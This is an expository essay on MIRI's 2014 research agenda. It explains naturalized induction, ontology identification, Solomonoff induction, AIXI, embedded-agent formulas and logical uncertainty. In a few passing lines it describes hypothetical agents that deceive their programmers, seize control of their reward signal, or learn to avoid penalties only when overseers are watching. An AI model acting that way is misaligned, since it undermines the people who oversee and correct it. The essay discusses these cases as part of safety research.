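# Naturalized Induction and Ontology Identification: Two Problems MIRI's Agenda Could Not State Formally

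## The 2014 agenda and what it counted as a formal problem

Naturalized induction and ontology identification are two open problems in the theory of artificial agents. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent and computes it, as the physical world computes any program running on a chip. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a goal refers to in a model of the world when the goal and the model use different terms. An ontology here is the set of objects and states that a model or a goal is about. For example, a person might want more money but have a model that contains only particles, and somebody then has to work out which arrangements of particles are money.

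The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, included both problems in a list it published in December 2014. MIRI's researchers expected machines to eventually overtake people in general reasoning, thought this could end in catastrophe, and wanted to turn that worry into mathematical problems people could start on at once. Researchers have still not agreed on a formal statement of either problem, meaning one exact enough that anyone can check a proposed solution against it. MIRI's standard for such a statement was a prediction problem Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964.

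### MIRI and its list

MIRI ran a yearly conference as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2012, when it sold the conference and took its present name, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was small in 2014, and its *2014 review* (2015) reports one full-time technical researcher at the start of that year, four by March 2015, and $1,237,557 in contributions for 2014. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein joined in April 2014 and wrote the agenda. The agenda's main purpose was recruitment. MIRI had open problems but very few people to work on them, and it wanted newcomers to be able to learn the material and contribute.

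*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from three challenges: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps people improve its design, given that the first version will contain mistakes. It then sets out six research topics. Four concern reliability: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a known program), and Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself). The other two are designs that tolerate human error and the learning of values. Naturalized induction and ontology identification both fall under realistic world-models.

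MIRI later retitled the paper *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A July 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* explains that MIRI had begun a second agenda, on machine learning systems, and wanted to distinguish the two. Near the beginning of the revised text, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the four tests they used to choose their topics.

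Soares and Fallenstein required a topic to be tractable, meaning concrete and open to immediate progress. It also had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because plenty of people already worked on it. It had to be focused, meaning useful for building aligned systems (ones that reliably pursue beneficial goals) in particular and not just intelligent systems in general. Finally, it had to be work that people could not safely delegate to machines. This last criterion rules out computer vision, since a capable artificial engineer would have its own reasons to improve its vision, but allows the design of agents that do not deceive their programmers, since nobody can hand that job to an agent with an incentive to deceive. Soares and Fallenstein also give a subtler reason against delegating. One could ask a machine for better approximations to ideal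 Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, because probability theory defines what the request means. Before anyone had that theory, "find good ways to revise how confident you are" would have been a much riskier request.

They acknowledged that the tests had limits. Some readers thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like ordinary AI theory, and they granted that progress there might make intelligent systems easier to build in general. They expected progress on the problems soon but found it "less clear whether they can be fully solved". In *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) relayed the view of Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, that researchers could show progress on such theoretical work by "discovering unbounded formal solutions" to problems that nobody yet knew how to solve even with unlimited computing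 power.

### Unlimited computing power first

The case for this method begins with the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that copies and mutates candidate designs, to make an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would never have seen this in a simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein argue that for systems smarter than people, testing plus a gut feeling is not enough without a formal understanding. This requires an exact account of the problem the system is meant to solve and an account of why this particular system should solve it. The second account can't be written until the system exists, but work on the first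 could begin in 2014.

The 2014 agenda uses chess as its example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton that played chess. Poe correctly thought that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out the steps in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but in chess neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply follows necessarily from the position.

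Claude Shannon answered him in 1950 with a method for playing chess perfectly. The method builds a tree with a branch from the current position for every legal move, then a branch from each new position for every reply, until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from these results. At each position, the player to move picks their best branch, and the result of that branch becomes the value of the position. *Unbounded analysis*, an encyclopedia-style article on MIRI's method, adds that the tree is finite because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

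No computer could build this tree. Searching it is an unbounded solution, which ignores limits on computing power but shows that people understand the problem in principle. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, needed several more ideas, including a way of skipping branches that cannot change the result. Still, a programmer who knows about trees and backtracking knows what a rule of thumb like counting the pieces is supposed to estimate. Soares and Fallenstein say it would be hard to justify any confidence in the rule without that knowledge.

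Soares became executive director in June 2015, and in July MIRI (2015) published his longer defence of the approach. He looked for problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. In his view, most AI research makes practical what researchers already know how to do by brute force. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. One can write a program that considers every hypothesis about the box up to some size, keeps those that fit the evidence, and gives the answers they predict will score well. The program would be hopelessly slow. Nobody could write even an impractical program for a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible, and MIRI worked on problems of that sort.

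Soares had precedents besides chess. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing developed the theory of computation before there were computers. Andrey Kolmogorov formalized probability after centuries in which attempts to formalize uncertainty had led to paradoxes. I think the difference between Kolmogorov's case and Shannon's matters a good deal here.

Chess had exact rules long before Shannon supplied the solution in 1950, and Poe could have recognized a checkmate. Kolmogorov had to settle what the rules of probability were. Soares called probability theory "a particularly good analogy", and it fits naturalized induction and ontology identification better than chess does, because both problems lack exact rules.

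*Unbounded analysis* tests whether someone has an exact problem yet by asking whether they could write pseudocode that would run on an impossibly large computer, with no unexplained helper that supplies the hard answers. For example, a philosopher might hold that a chess program should pick the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and write a paper in which a Greek letter stands for that quantity. The paper looks formal, but although the philosopher can program the parts that read the moves and draw the board, they cannot program the part that computes goodness. The article also warns that a paper that was too easy to write may have missed the point of a confusing problem in one of two ways. The researcher may have simplified until the confusing part was gone, which makes the pseudocode easy to write but sheds no light on the original question. Or they may have put the confusing part into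 a leftover term in an equation and never said how to compute it, which fails the test for the same reason the Greek letter does.

In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the online discussion of the paper's release, one critic objected to the chess analogy on the grounds that engineers building bridges and aircraft knew the basic physics and still needed experiments alongside the theory. The critic also doubted that there was any ideal function for heuristics to approximate, since human intelligence looks like a collection of heuristics and ways of learning more of them. One of the agenda's authors replied that practical work was necessary too, but that anyone who could build such a collection with limited computing power should be able to explain how to do it with unlimited power, which is strictly easier. That is a fair reply, but it does not show that the explanation would be short or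 general enough to count as a theory.

### Solomonoff's induction problem

The model for a formal statement is a prediction game. An environment outputs one bit per turn, and an agent must predict each bit from the earlier ones. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) divides the description of this game into three questions: which environments are possible, how to score an agent in each one, and which distribution over environments to score it against.

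Solomonoff allowed any computable environment. Formally, the set $T$ contains every Turing machine (an idealized computer running a fixed program) that writes its output on a tape and never goes back. An agent $A$ is a function that takes the bits so far and returns a number $A_t$, its probability that the next bit is 1. Write $M_t$ for the bit that machine $M$ actually puts out on turn $t$, and $\lceil M\rceil$ for the last turn on which it puts out anything, which may be infinity. The score of $A$ on $M$ is then

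$$S_M(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{\lceil M\rceil} \Big[ M_t \log(A_t) + (1-M_t)\log(1-A_t) \Big]$$

Only one of the two terms counts on any turn, because $M_t$ is either 1 or 0. So the agent gets the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This is zero if it was certain and right, about −0.69 (in natural logarithms) if it gave each outcome a probability of one half, and minus infinity if it was certain and wrong.

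The distribution does most of the work. If it held only one environment, the best agent would be one with that environment written into it, and nobody would call that learning. Solomonoff gave more weight to simpler environments. There are $2^N$ possible descriptions of $N$ bits, so the longer the descriptions, the less probability each can have if the total is to stay finite. With $\langle M\rangle$ for the number of bits it takes to specify $M$ to some fixed universal machine, the weight of $M$ is $2^{-\langle M\rangle}$, and each extra bit halves it. Starting probabilities of this kind are a simplicity prior. The whole problem is to find the agent that maximizes

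$$SI(A) = \sum_{M\in T} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

The sum may fail to converge, though Soares notes that the score still serves to compare agents.

The ideal solution, Solomonoff induction, follows almost directly. Start with the simplicity weights. After each bit, throw out every program that did not produce it. Then predict a 1 with a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next bit is 1. Suppose there were only three programs:

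| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Share at the start | Share after a first bit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 bits | 1111… | 1/4 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Q | 3 bits | 0101… | 1/8 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| R | 4 bits | 0000… | 1/16 | 1/7 | 1/3 |

Before seeing any bits, the agent assigns probability 4/7 to a 1, because only P starts with a 1. The first bit is 0, which rules out P, the simplest hypothesis, and leaves Q and R in the same two-to-one ratio as before. Q's next bit is 1 and R's is 0, so the agent now assigns probability 2/3 to a 1. If the bits come from Q, the second bit rules out R and the agent makes no more errors. Its total score is then log(3/7) + log(2/3), or about −1.25.

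With a formal statement, we can compare agents by calculation, as the same example shows. A rival agent that works the same way but starts with equal shares of one third does better than Solomonoff's agent if the bits come from Q or R, and worse if they come from P. Averaged over the three programs, weighted by the starting shares in the table, Solomonoff's agent scores about −0.96 and the rival about −1.10. Anyone who accepts that distribution can conclude from the formula that Solomonoff's agent is better, without a theory of good reasoning.

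Solomonoff's choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as a justification for a measure of intelligence built on the same weights. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. But these objections concern whether Solomonoff picked the right problem. Putting other weights into the formula produces a different problem that is stated just as exactly.

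No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because that would require determining whether each program will ever output another bit. It is still very strong as an ideal. Soares cites Solomonoff's 1978 proof that if the bits come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. He also mentions that Solomonoff originally posed his problem in terms of this solution, which fits awkwardly with the advice to state the problem first. The version with three questions and a score is a later reconstruction.

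### Hutter's extension to actions and rewards

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the game so that the agent acts as well as predicts. On every turn the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environments are still programs and the weights are still $2^{-\langle M\rangle}$, but the score is now the total reward $R_M(A)$ that agent $A$ collects in environment $M$.

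Shane Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), made this into a measure of intelligence, which they describe informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones. The usual device is a discount rate, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence, and they wanted a single one. So they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. In Soares's notation, with $T_r$ for that set of environments, the score is

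$$LH(A) = \sum_{M\in T_r} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_M(A)$$

Hutter's ideal agent for this problem is AIXI. It weights environments by simplicity and discards those that its observations contradict, as Solomonoff's predictor does. It then considers every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, calculates the expected reward of each under the surviving environments, and takes the first action of the best sequence. AIXI is uncomputable, as Solomonoff induction is, and Hutter, like Solomonoff, posed the problem by presenting its solution.

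Soares took AIXI as evidence that the method is useful. In July 2015, he wrote that the founders of Google DeepMind counted the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that it was time to work on general AI. He also said that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI. The evidence therefore concerns confidence and shared concepts, and does not show that engineers used the theory to build anything.

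Both ideals describe a Cartesian agent, which is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through input and output channels. A real machine is an embedded agent, a part of the world it reasons about, with no fixed boundary between the two. The critic in the online discussion said that AIXI already was general intelligence with unlimited computing power. The agenda's author disagreed, partly because AIXI leaves naturalized induction unsolved no matter how much computing power it has.

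### The wording of the two items

Soares and Fallenstein, in a footnote, call the Legg-Hutter measure "the type of formalization we are looking for", while noting its simplifying assumptions. They had no formalization of that type for naturalized induction or ontology identification.

For naturalized induction, the 2014 agenda asks "What, formally, is the induction problem" that faces an agent "embedded within and computed by its environment". It then repeats Solomonoff's three questions for this agent. The first is "What is the set of environments which embed the agent?" Solomonoff could admit every program, but most programs contain no copy of any given agent. The other two are "What constitutes a simplicity prior over that set?" and "How is the agent scored?" The agenda is openly asking for a formal statement of the problem. In his 2015 report, Soares wrote that a formalization "on par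 with Solomonoff's" would be a significant advance.

The item on ontology identification contains two questions about a goal in some ontology and a world-model. The first is "how can the ontology of the goals be identified in the world model?" and the second is which types of world-model permit this. Here the gap is in how the agent is scored. Hutter's agent is scored by a reward signal, so it may score well simply by seizing control of the signal. Scoring it on what happens in the world instead requires looking inside the environment and finding the things the goal is about. The item's wording does not specify what form a world-model takes or what would make an identification correct, so two researchers with rival methods would have no equivalent of $SI(A)$ for evaluating them.

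Both problems still met the tractability requirement that a problem be concrete, because a newcomer could see which parts had yet to be specified, namely a set of environments, a score, and a distribution. Solomonoff and Hutter had each presented a solution from which others could work out the problem it solved, but in 2014 nobody had such a solution for either of these two problems.

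## Naturalized induction: the 2015 attempt to state it

Before Soares published his report in January 2015, others had tried to model the agent as part of its world. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published a formula for such an agent in 2012, but it takes the agent's beliefs as given. In 2013 and 2014 Rob Bensinger wrote five posts on the discussion site LessWrong about the kind of beliefs the agent would need, but he had no formula. Soares tried to state the whole problem in the form Solomonoff had used, and was left with three questions he couldn't answer.

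### Orseau and Ring's formula

The Legg-Hutter measure gives its agent unlimited computing time and a program and memory that nothing in the environment can touch. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed these privileges in stages. They first limited the agent's computing time and memory, following Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which ranks the programs a given machine can run by how well they do on that machine. Next they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory. Finally they removed the agent's separate computer, so that the environment computes the agent. Actions and observations then drop out of the formula, because the environment can write anything directly into the agent's memory.

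What remains is a string of bits. Write $\pi_t$ for the state of the agent's bits at time $t$. The designers choose the starting string $\pi_1$, which may have at most $\tilde l$ bits, and the environment does everything after that. The best starting string is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

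Here $\rho$ is the probability of each next state given the earlier ones, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1 for the history so far, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 so that the total stays finite. To value a history, we take each possible next state, add the utility at that step to the value of everything that follows, and average the results using $\rho$. The best permitted starting string is the one with the highest value.

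Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the best patch may be one that detects and avoids them. No boundary separates the agent from the rest of the grid, and the heart may drift out of the original square. Orseau and Ring remark that after the first steps, $\pi_t$ may only identify the part of the world that the utility function evaluates.

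The formula also avoids a regress. An embedded agent changes the world by computing, so an agent that works out the consequences of its actions would have to include the consequences of working them out. Orseau and Ring value each starting string by what happens when the environment runs it, rather than designing an agent to handle this problem. The highest-valued string handles self-reference to whatever extent increases its value.

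That does not indicate what the winning string looks like. In work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares say this framework fits the real world better than the traditional one. But they find problems when an agent treats future versions of itself as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naively designed agent can reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever.

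In a footnote to the 2015 report, Soares himself objected that the formula "sheds little light" on naturalized induction, because it needs a distribution $\rho$ that already describes our beliefs about the environment. Programmers who know what they believe can use the formula to define the best program to write, but an induction problem is about how to arrive at those beliefs.

Orseau and Ring had partly anticipated this. While building up to the formula, they suggest thinking of $\rho$ as a mixture of all computable environments, biased by whatever relevant knowledge people have, though they concede that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. The bias is essential because in this framework the environment determines what the agent's bits do, as a processor determines what a piece of machine code does. An unbiased mixture would include worlds that run the string in every possible machine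 language and worlds that erase it, so programmers would have no particular machine to write code for. Solomonoff's agent doesn't face this difficulty because it runs outside the environment. Soares's objection therefore holds, but Orseau and Ring had still supplied a way to place an agent in an environment and a general form for its score.

### Bensinger's bridge rules

Bensinger was writing up ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had posted on Facebook. Bensinger's first post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), features an imaginary agent called Cai that sees four patches of color at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai believes it is a black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid. The tiles are black, white or gray and change according to fixed laws. Cai can't use a hypothesis about tiles to predict the colors it sees unless it also has a rule linking the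 two, such as "black tiles look cyan". Bensinger calls this a bridge rule. When an agent gives the rule a probability and revises that probability based on evidence, he calls the rule a bridge hypothesis.

Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit everything Cai has seen but predict different colors next. Under Hypothesis A, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta, but the tiles' laws have several exceptions. Under Hypothesis B, the tiles follow only one law, that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, but the bridge rule has an exception for gray tiles to the north, which look cyan.

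An agent therefore has to balance simple physics against simple bridge rules, and Bensinger shows that either extreme produces nonsense. If bridge rules can be arbitrarily complicated, the universe might be a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some complex experience. If the rules have to be trivial, the world must consist of objects shaped just like the agent's experiences.

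AIXI always assumes that its experience is whatever the environment's program outputs. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that this fixed bridge rule prevents it from representing damage or changes to itself. When AIXI plans, it assumes it will choose every future action by reasoning from an intact memory of its past. Even if it had an excellent model of the robot that houses it and a scanner that reports the state of its own transistors, it would treat the scanner's output as one more sequence to predict. None of its hypotheses is about a physical object that does its reasoning and could break, so it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. For the same reason, it would not understand that an upgrade could improve its later decisions.

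### Replies on AIXI's behalf

Bensinger wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests training the agent by lowering its reward whenever it gets close to something dangerous, such as a cliff. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn which things its trainers think are dangerous, and they may overlook some. It would also learn to expect small, temporary penalties, so it might still jump in case there is a large reward at the bottom. And it might notice that penalties come only when somebody's hand is near the reward button.

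Xia then suggests adding hypotheses in which the agent's experience stops. Bensinger answers that for any program that produces the agent's past experience and then stops, some simpler program produces the same experience and keeps going, so an agent that has never died would not expect to die.

This answer is too strong. As one commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* pointed out, standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs run forever without producing more output. Such a program could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. AIXI can also represent something that works just like death, since a program can simulate a world in which, once a certain object breaks, the agent's actions have no effect and its reward is always zero. An agent that believed this would protect the object as carefully as if it believed the object was its brain.

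So the dispute is about whether AIXI would come to believe such a hypothesis before it made a fatal mistake. A commenter, itaibn0, described a case where it plausibly would. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines that share data but are in different places. It finds that whenever one breaks, it can no longer see or act in that place. It could then work out what would happen if they all broke.

Another commenter had discussed the anvil with Hutter and thought that Hutter didn't expect it to matter in practice. On this view, an agent builds a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera, as people see their own hands when they write. The commenter thought the part of the hardware that produces and stores the agent's actions might be an exception. This exception is serious because the anvil would smash that part.

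Bensinger had argued that humans must reason differently from AIXI, since they don't drop anvils on their heads. A commenter, Cyan, replied that his children would have made that kind of mistake if their parents hadn't been watching. Bensinger agreed that a better design might not be enough without good data. He also said his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually developed one.

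Nobody in the discussion proved it either way, though researchers later altered AIXI to predict its own actions. Bensinger's alternative was an agent that looks for simple, lawful universes connected to its experience by simple bridge hypotheses. He admitted that this was still informal and that Xia could reasonably worry it had flaws nobody could see yet.

### Which environments contain the agent?

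MIRI's *New report* announced Soares's paper as the fifth of six reports on the research agenda. Soares wants a score like Solomonoff's $SI(A)$. Since most programs contain no copy of a given agent, he suggests summing only over those that "embed" the agent's algorithm, then asks what it means for a program to embed an algorithm.

An answer would be a test that takes an algorithm and an environment and determines whether the environment runs the algorithm, and where. Searching the environment for the algorithm's text would not work, because a world can store a program without running it, and a brain contains no text. It would be better to look for a part of the environment whose states match the algorithm's steps, but this requires a rule for which physical states count as which steps. That rule is again a bridge rule, which the researcher now has to choose. If any rule is allowed, Bensinger's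 apricot counts as running every algorithm.

Soares says only that intuitions about embedding "have been difficult to formalize". His suggestion also has a problem he doesn't discuss. In Solomonoff's problem every agent faces the same environments, so we can compare their scores. If each algorithm faces only the environments that embed it, one agent may beat another just because its environments are easier. Orseau and Ring avoid this by giving the environment a place for the agent, such as a tape, where designers can write any string. The designers can then test every agent in the same environments, but they have to accept a fixed starting place.

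The set must also include the real world, even if the programmers are wrong about physics, because an agent that is supposed to surpass their knowledge should be able to learn that they are wrong. Soares notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, seems computable to any finite precision, which might suggest that the set of all programs is large enough. But scientists once thought that reality was Newtonian, and current physics may also turn out to be wrong. Soares asks which set of possible environments definitely contains reality, but doesn't propose one.

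### How should one score learning?

In Solomonoff's game, the agent's predictions don't affect which bits it sees or how many. An embedded agent can affect both, and Soares asks whether it should get credit for building new sensors or for making its environment easier to predict.

Keeping Solomonoff's logarithmic score would reward an agent that has stopped learning. Suppose an agent covers its camera so that it sees only darkness, and predicts each dark bit with probability 0.99. Over 100 bits it scores about −1.0, while an agent that leaves its camera uncovered and can only guess scores about −69.

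The other case involves an agent that destroys itself. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so no turn can add to the score. An agent that guesses for ten turns and then destroys itself scores about −6.9. An agent that survives for 100 turns and gives probability 0.9 to the correct bit every time scores about −10.5, which is worse. Averaging the score per turn would fix this but would still reward covering the camera.

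One alternative is to score what the agent knows about the world, including the parts it can't see. This requires finding the agent's beliefs in its physical state and working out what they are about. It also requires deciding whose beliefs count if the agent rewrites its own program or builds a second machine that predicts better than it does. Orseau and Ring's utility function can depend on the whole history, so designers could in principle use it to reward knowledge, but they would first have to define knowledge.

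Soares says that Solomonoff's prediction task doesn't cover these questions, and that success is much harder to define when the environment can act on the agent's internals and the boundary between agent and environment can move. The report contains no score for learning. Soares turns next to how to score an agent on its goals, which leads to ontology identification.

### A simplicity prior over possible realities

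Given a set of environments, one still needs a distribution over them. Soares says only that this distribution must capture reality's bias towards simplicity, and that defining it "may be nontrivial".

Part of the difficulty is deciding what has to be simple. In Solomonoff's problem, a hypothesis is a program that outputs the agent's observations, so its length covers everything. A hypothesis about a world that contains the agent has two parts: a description of the world, and a bridge rule that locates the agent and translates physical events into its observations. Suppose that Cai's Hypothesis A takes 30 bits for its laws and 5 for its bridge rule, while Hypothesis B takes 15 and 12. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what one counts:

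| What the prior counts | Length of A | Length of B | Starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws only | 30 bits | 15 bits | 32,768 to 1 for B |
| Bridge rule only | 5 bits | 12 bits | 128 to 1 for A |
| Both | 35 bits | 27 bits | 256 to 1 for B |

If only the laws counted toward a hypothesis's complexity, a very short program that runs every other program in turn, a few steps at a time, would get a great deal of weight. That program contains every computable world, and therefore every computable agent, but it predicts nothing in particular for any one of them. Counting the bridge rule as well fixes this, because picking out one agent from all those worlds takes many bits.

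But bridge rules can be very long. Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) points out that a bridge rule may have to translate something like a quantum wavefunction into a camera's pixel values, which makes the whole hypothesis considerably longer. Kosoy also considers the reply that the length doesn't matter much, since an inductor makes only a limited number of mistakes before it learns even a long rule.

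Bensinger had proposed counting both parts, but neither he nor Soares wrote down the prior. Soares expected that a good formalization would help explain how a reasoner should take its own existence into account when forming beliefs, and which priors an ideal reasoner would use. But he wrote that it was "not yet clear how to approach" any of the three questions.

### The Heating Up game

Soares describes a case that he says Hutter's framework cannot represent. An agent faces a box containing ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, which is all the box is designed to give out. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires reversing a hash, which is easy to compute but takes a very large amount of computation to reverse. The box also has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. An agent that stays cool gets a reward of 1 for P or 10 for X, and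 an agent that overheats gets 0 whatever it does.

Soares says that no combination of an environment $M$ and an agent $A$ captures this game. In the Legg-Hutter measure, an agent is a function from observations to actions, and the environment receives only the actions. Suppose two agents both choose X, but one finds the answer by brute force and overheats, while the other happens to have the answer stored in its memory and stays cool. They give the same action for every observation, so they are the same function, and every environment must give them the same reward. In the Heating Up game, though, one gets 0 and the other gets 10.

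The proof works only if heat cannot reach the environment. Suppose that on each turn the agent's machine sends the environment its temperature along with the action. An ordinary program can then use both to compute a reward of 1, 10 or 0. The agent is now a program running on a particular machine, because a function alone has no temperature, but it is still separate from the environment.

Russell's framework already comes close to this. As Orseau and Ring describe it, a machine runs the agent's program for a fixed time on each turn, say a hundredth of a second, and sends a default action if the program hasn't chosen one. If heat depended only on thinking time, the environment could count the default actions before X and give no reward if there were too many.

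Soares is right about Hutter's framework, but he goes too far in concluding that evaluators can't treat the agent as separate from the environment in such a game. They can if they know in advance which side effects of computing matter. That requirement is a real limitation, since a box that detected radio noise would need another channel, and Bird and Layzell's circuit suggests how easily designers could overlook the need for one.

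Orseau and Ring's formula needs no such list, because the environment computes the agent and produces whatever heat or noise results. Suppose the designers are choosing between a program that takes one prize and a program that tries a shortcut for X. If they think the shortcut will work with probability $p$ and otherwise overheat, its expected reward is $10p$, so they should choose it if $p$ is above one tenth. The formula can therefore represent the game exactly, but the answer depends on $p$, which comes from beliefs the designers have to supply, as Soares complained.

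The game also raises the question of what an agent could have done. AIXI can compare its options because its model of the environment accepts any action as input. But a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will output only one action, and Soares asks what it means to suppose that it outputs another. Orseau and Ring instead compare different starting programs, which makes sense for a designer who hasn't written one yet but doesn't help an agent that is already running and has to choose between P and X. Soares left this question to MIRI's work on decision theory.

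### The inductor that rules itself out

Soares shows why we can't achieve naturalized induction just by making Solomonoff's predictor small enough to fit inside a world. Ordinary Solomonoff induction works by being larger than its environment, since it considers every program and assumes that one of them is the real world. A smaller version could consider only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps between turns, as Hutter did in AIXItl, his computable version of AIXI.

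If $l = 10$ and $t = 1{,}000$, there are up to 1,023 programs shorter than ten bits. Running them all to the 1,000-step limit takes the inductor about a million steps per turn. A world that contains the inductor has to carry out those steps, so it takes more than 1,000 steps per turn. The inductor considers only worlds that take 1,000 steps or fewer, so it gives probability zero to every world that contains it, including the real one.

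More evidence can't correct this, because Bayesian updating multiplies a hypothesis's probability by how well it fits the data, so a probability of zero stays zero. Raising $t$ doesn't help either, because the inductor then runs each program for longer, so the world that contains it also takes longer to run and still exceeds the limit.

How much harm this does depends on what the inductor has to predict. It may not need a true hypothesis if another that takes little computation gives the right observations. Xia makes a similar point in Bensinger's dialogue, that a brain can think about a galaxy without having a galaxy's computing power. An inductor that predicts the weather might lose nothing by ruling out its own existence. It runs into difficulty when it has to predict something that depends on its own calculations, such as the temperature of its chip or the output of an identical machine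 next to it. In general, no program within the inductor's limits can reproduce those calculations, because they take more steps than the inductor allows any hypothesis.

Soares concluded that an embedded agent must be able to reason about environments it can't compute. This requires reasoning under logical uncertainty, because the agent has no time to finish the calculations. He thought it might be possible to build a version of Solomonoff induction that reasons this way, but in January 2015 no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed.

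## Logical uncertainty: an item on the same list that was formalized

Logical uncertainty, which Soares thought naturalized induction depended on, also had no agreed test of success in 2014. By September 2016 it had one, after five researchers at MIRI stated a criterion for reasoning well about logic with limited time and proved that an algorithm meets it.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate logical uncertainty with a box containing an elaborate machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory allows someone to be unsure which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows which chute the ball will come out of, however complicated the machine is.

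The assumption follows from the basic rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because anything implies a mathematical truth. Anyone who obeys the rule must then be as sure of the claim as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation. The rule therefore allows only the probabilities one and zero, so a person who hasn't computed the digit can't give the sensible answer, one in ten.

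### Candidates without a test

The 2014 agenda asked how a limited reasoner should handle possibilities that are in fact logically impossible, such as a machine of known design dropping a ball from the wrong chute. In the literature on probabilities for logical sentences, which goes back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964, the standard ideal was to spread probability over all the consistent ways of labelling every sentence true or false. A limited reasoner cannot tell which labellings are consistent, but it can work with those that look consistent so far and drop each one when it finds a contradiction.

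Soares and Fallenstein also asked for a logical prior, meaning the starting probabilities, but they had no standard for judging proposals. They wrote that it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable in a logical prior", or which were possible.

Several people had proposed priors anyway. Abram Demski's 2012 prior builds a complete theory by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that doesn't contradict those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory, and a computer can approximate this more and more closely. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts, describes a variant that draws programs instead of sentences. Paul Christiano proposed another prior in 2014, but Soares and Fallenstein thought neither his nor Demski's was fully satisfactory. Hutter and colleagues had defined a more desirable one in 2013, but Will Sawin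 and Demski proved that no computer can approximate it.

Sawin and Demski's result came out of a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. The result concerns statements that something holds for every number, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It seems reasonable that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true statement like this should approach certainty. Sawin and Demski proved that any computable method that does so, and meets some plausible consistency conditions, ends up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true statements of a more complicated form. These are statements that for every number there is another number with some property, such as the claim that there is always a larger pair of twin primes.

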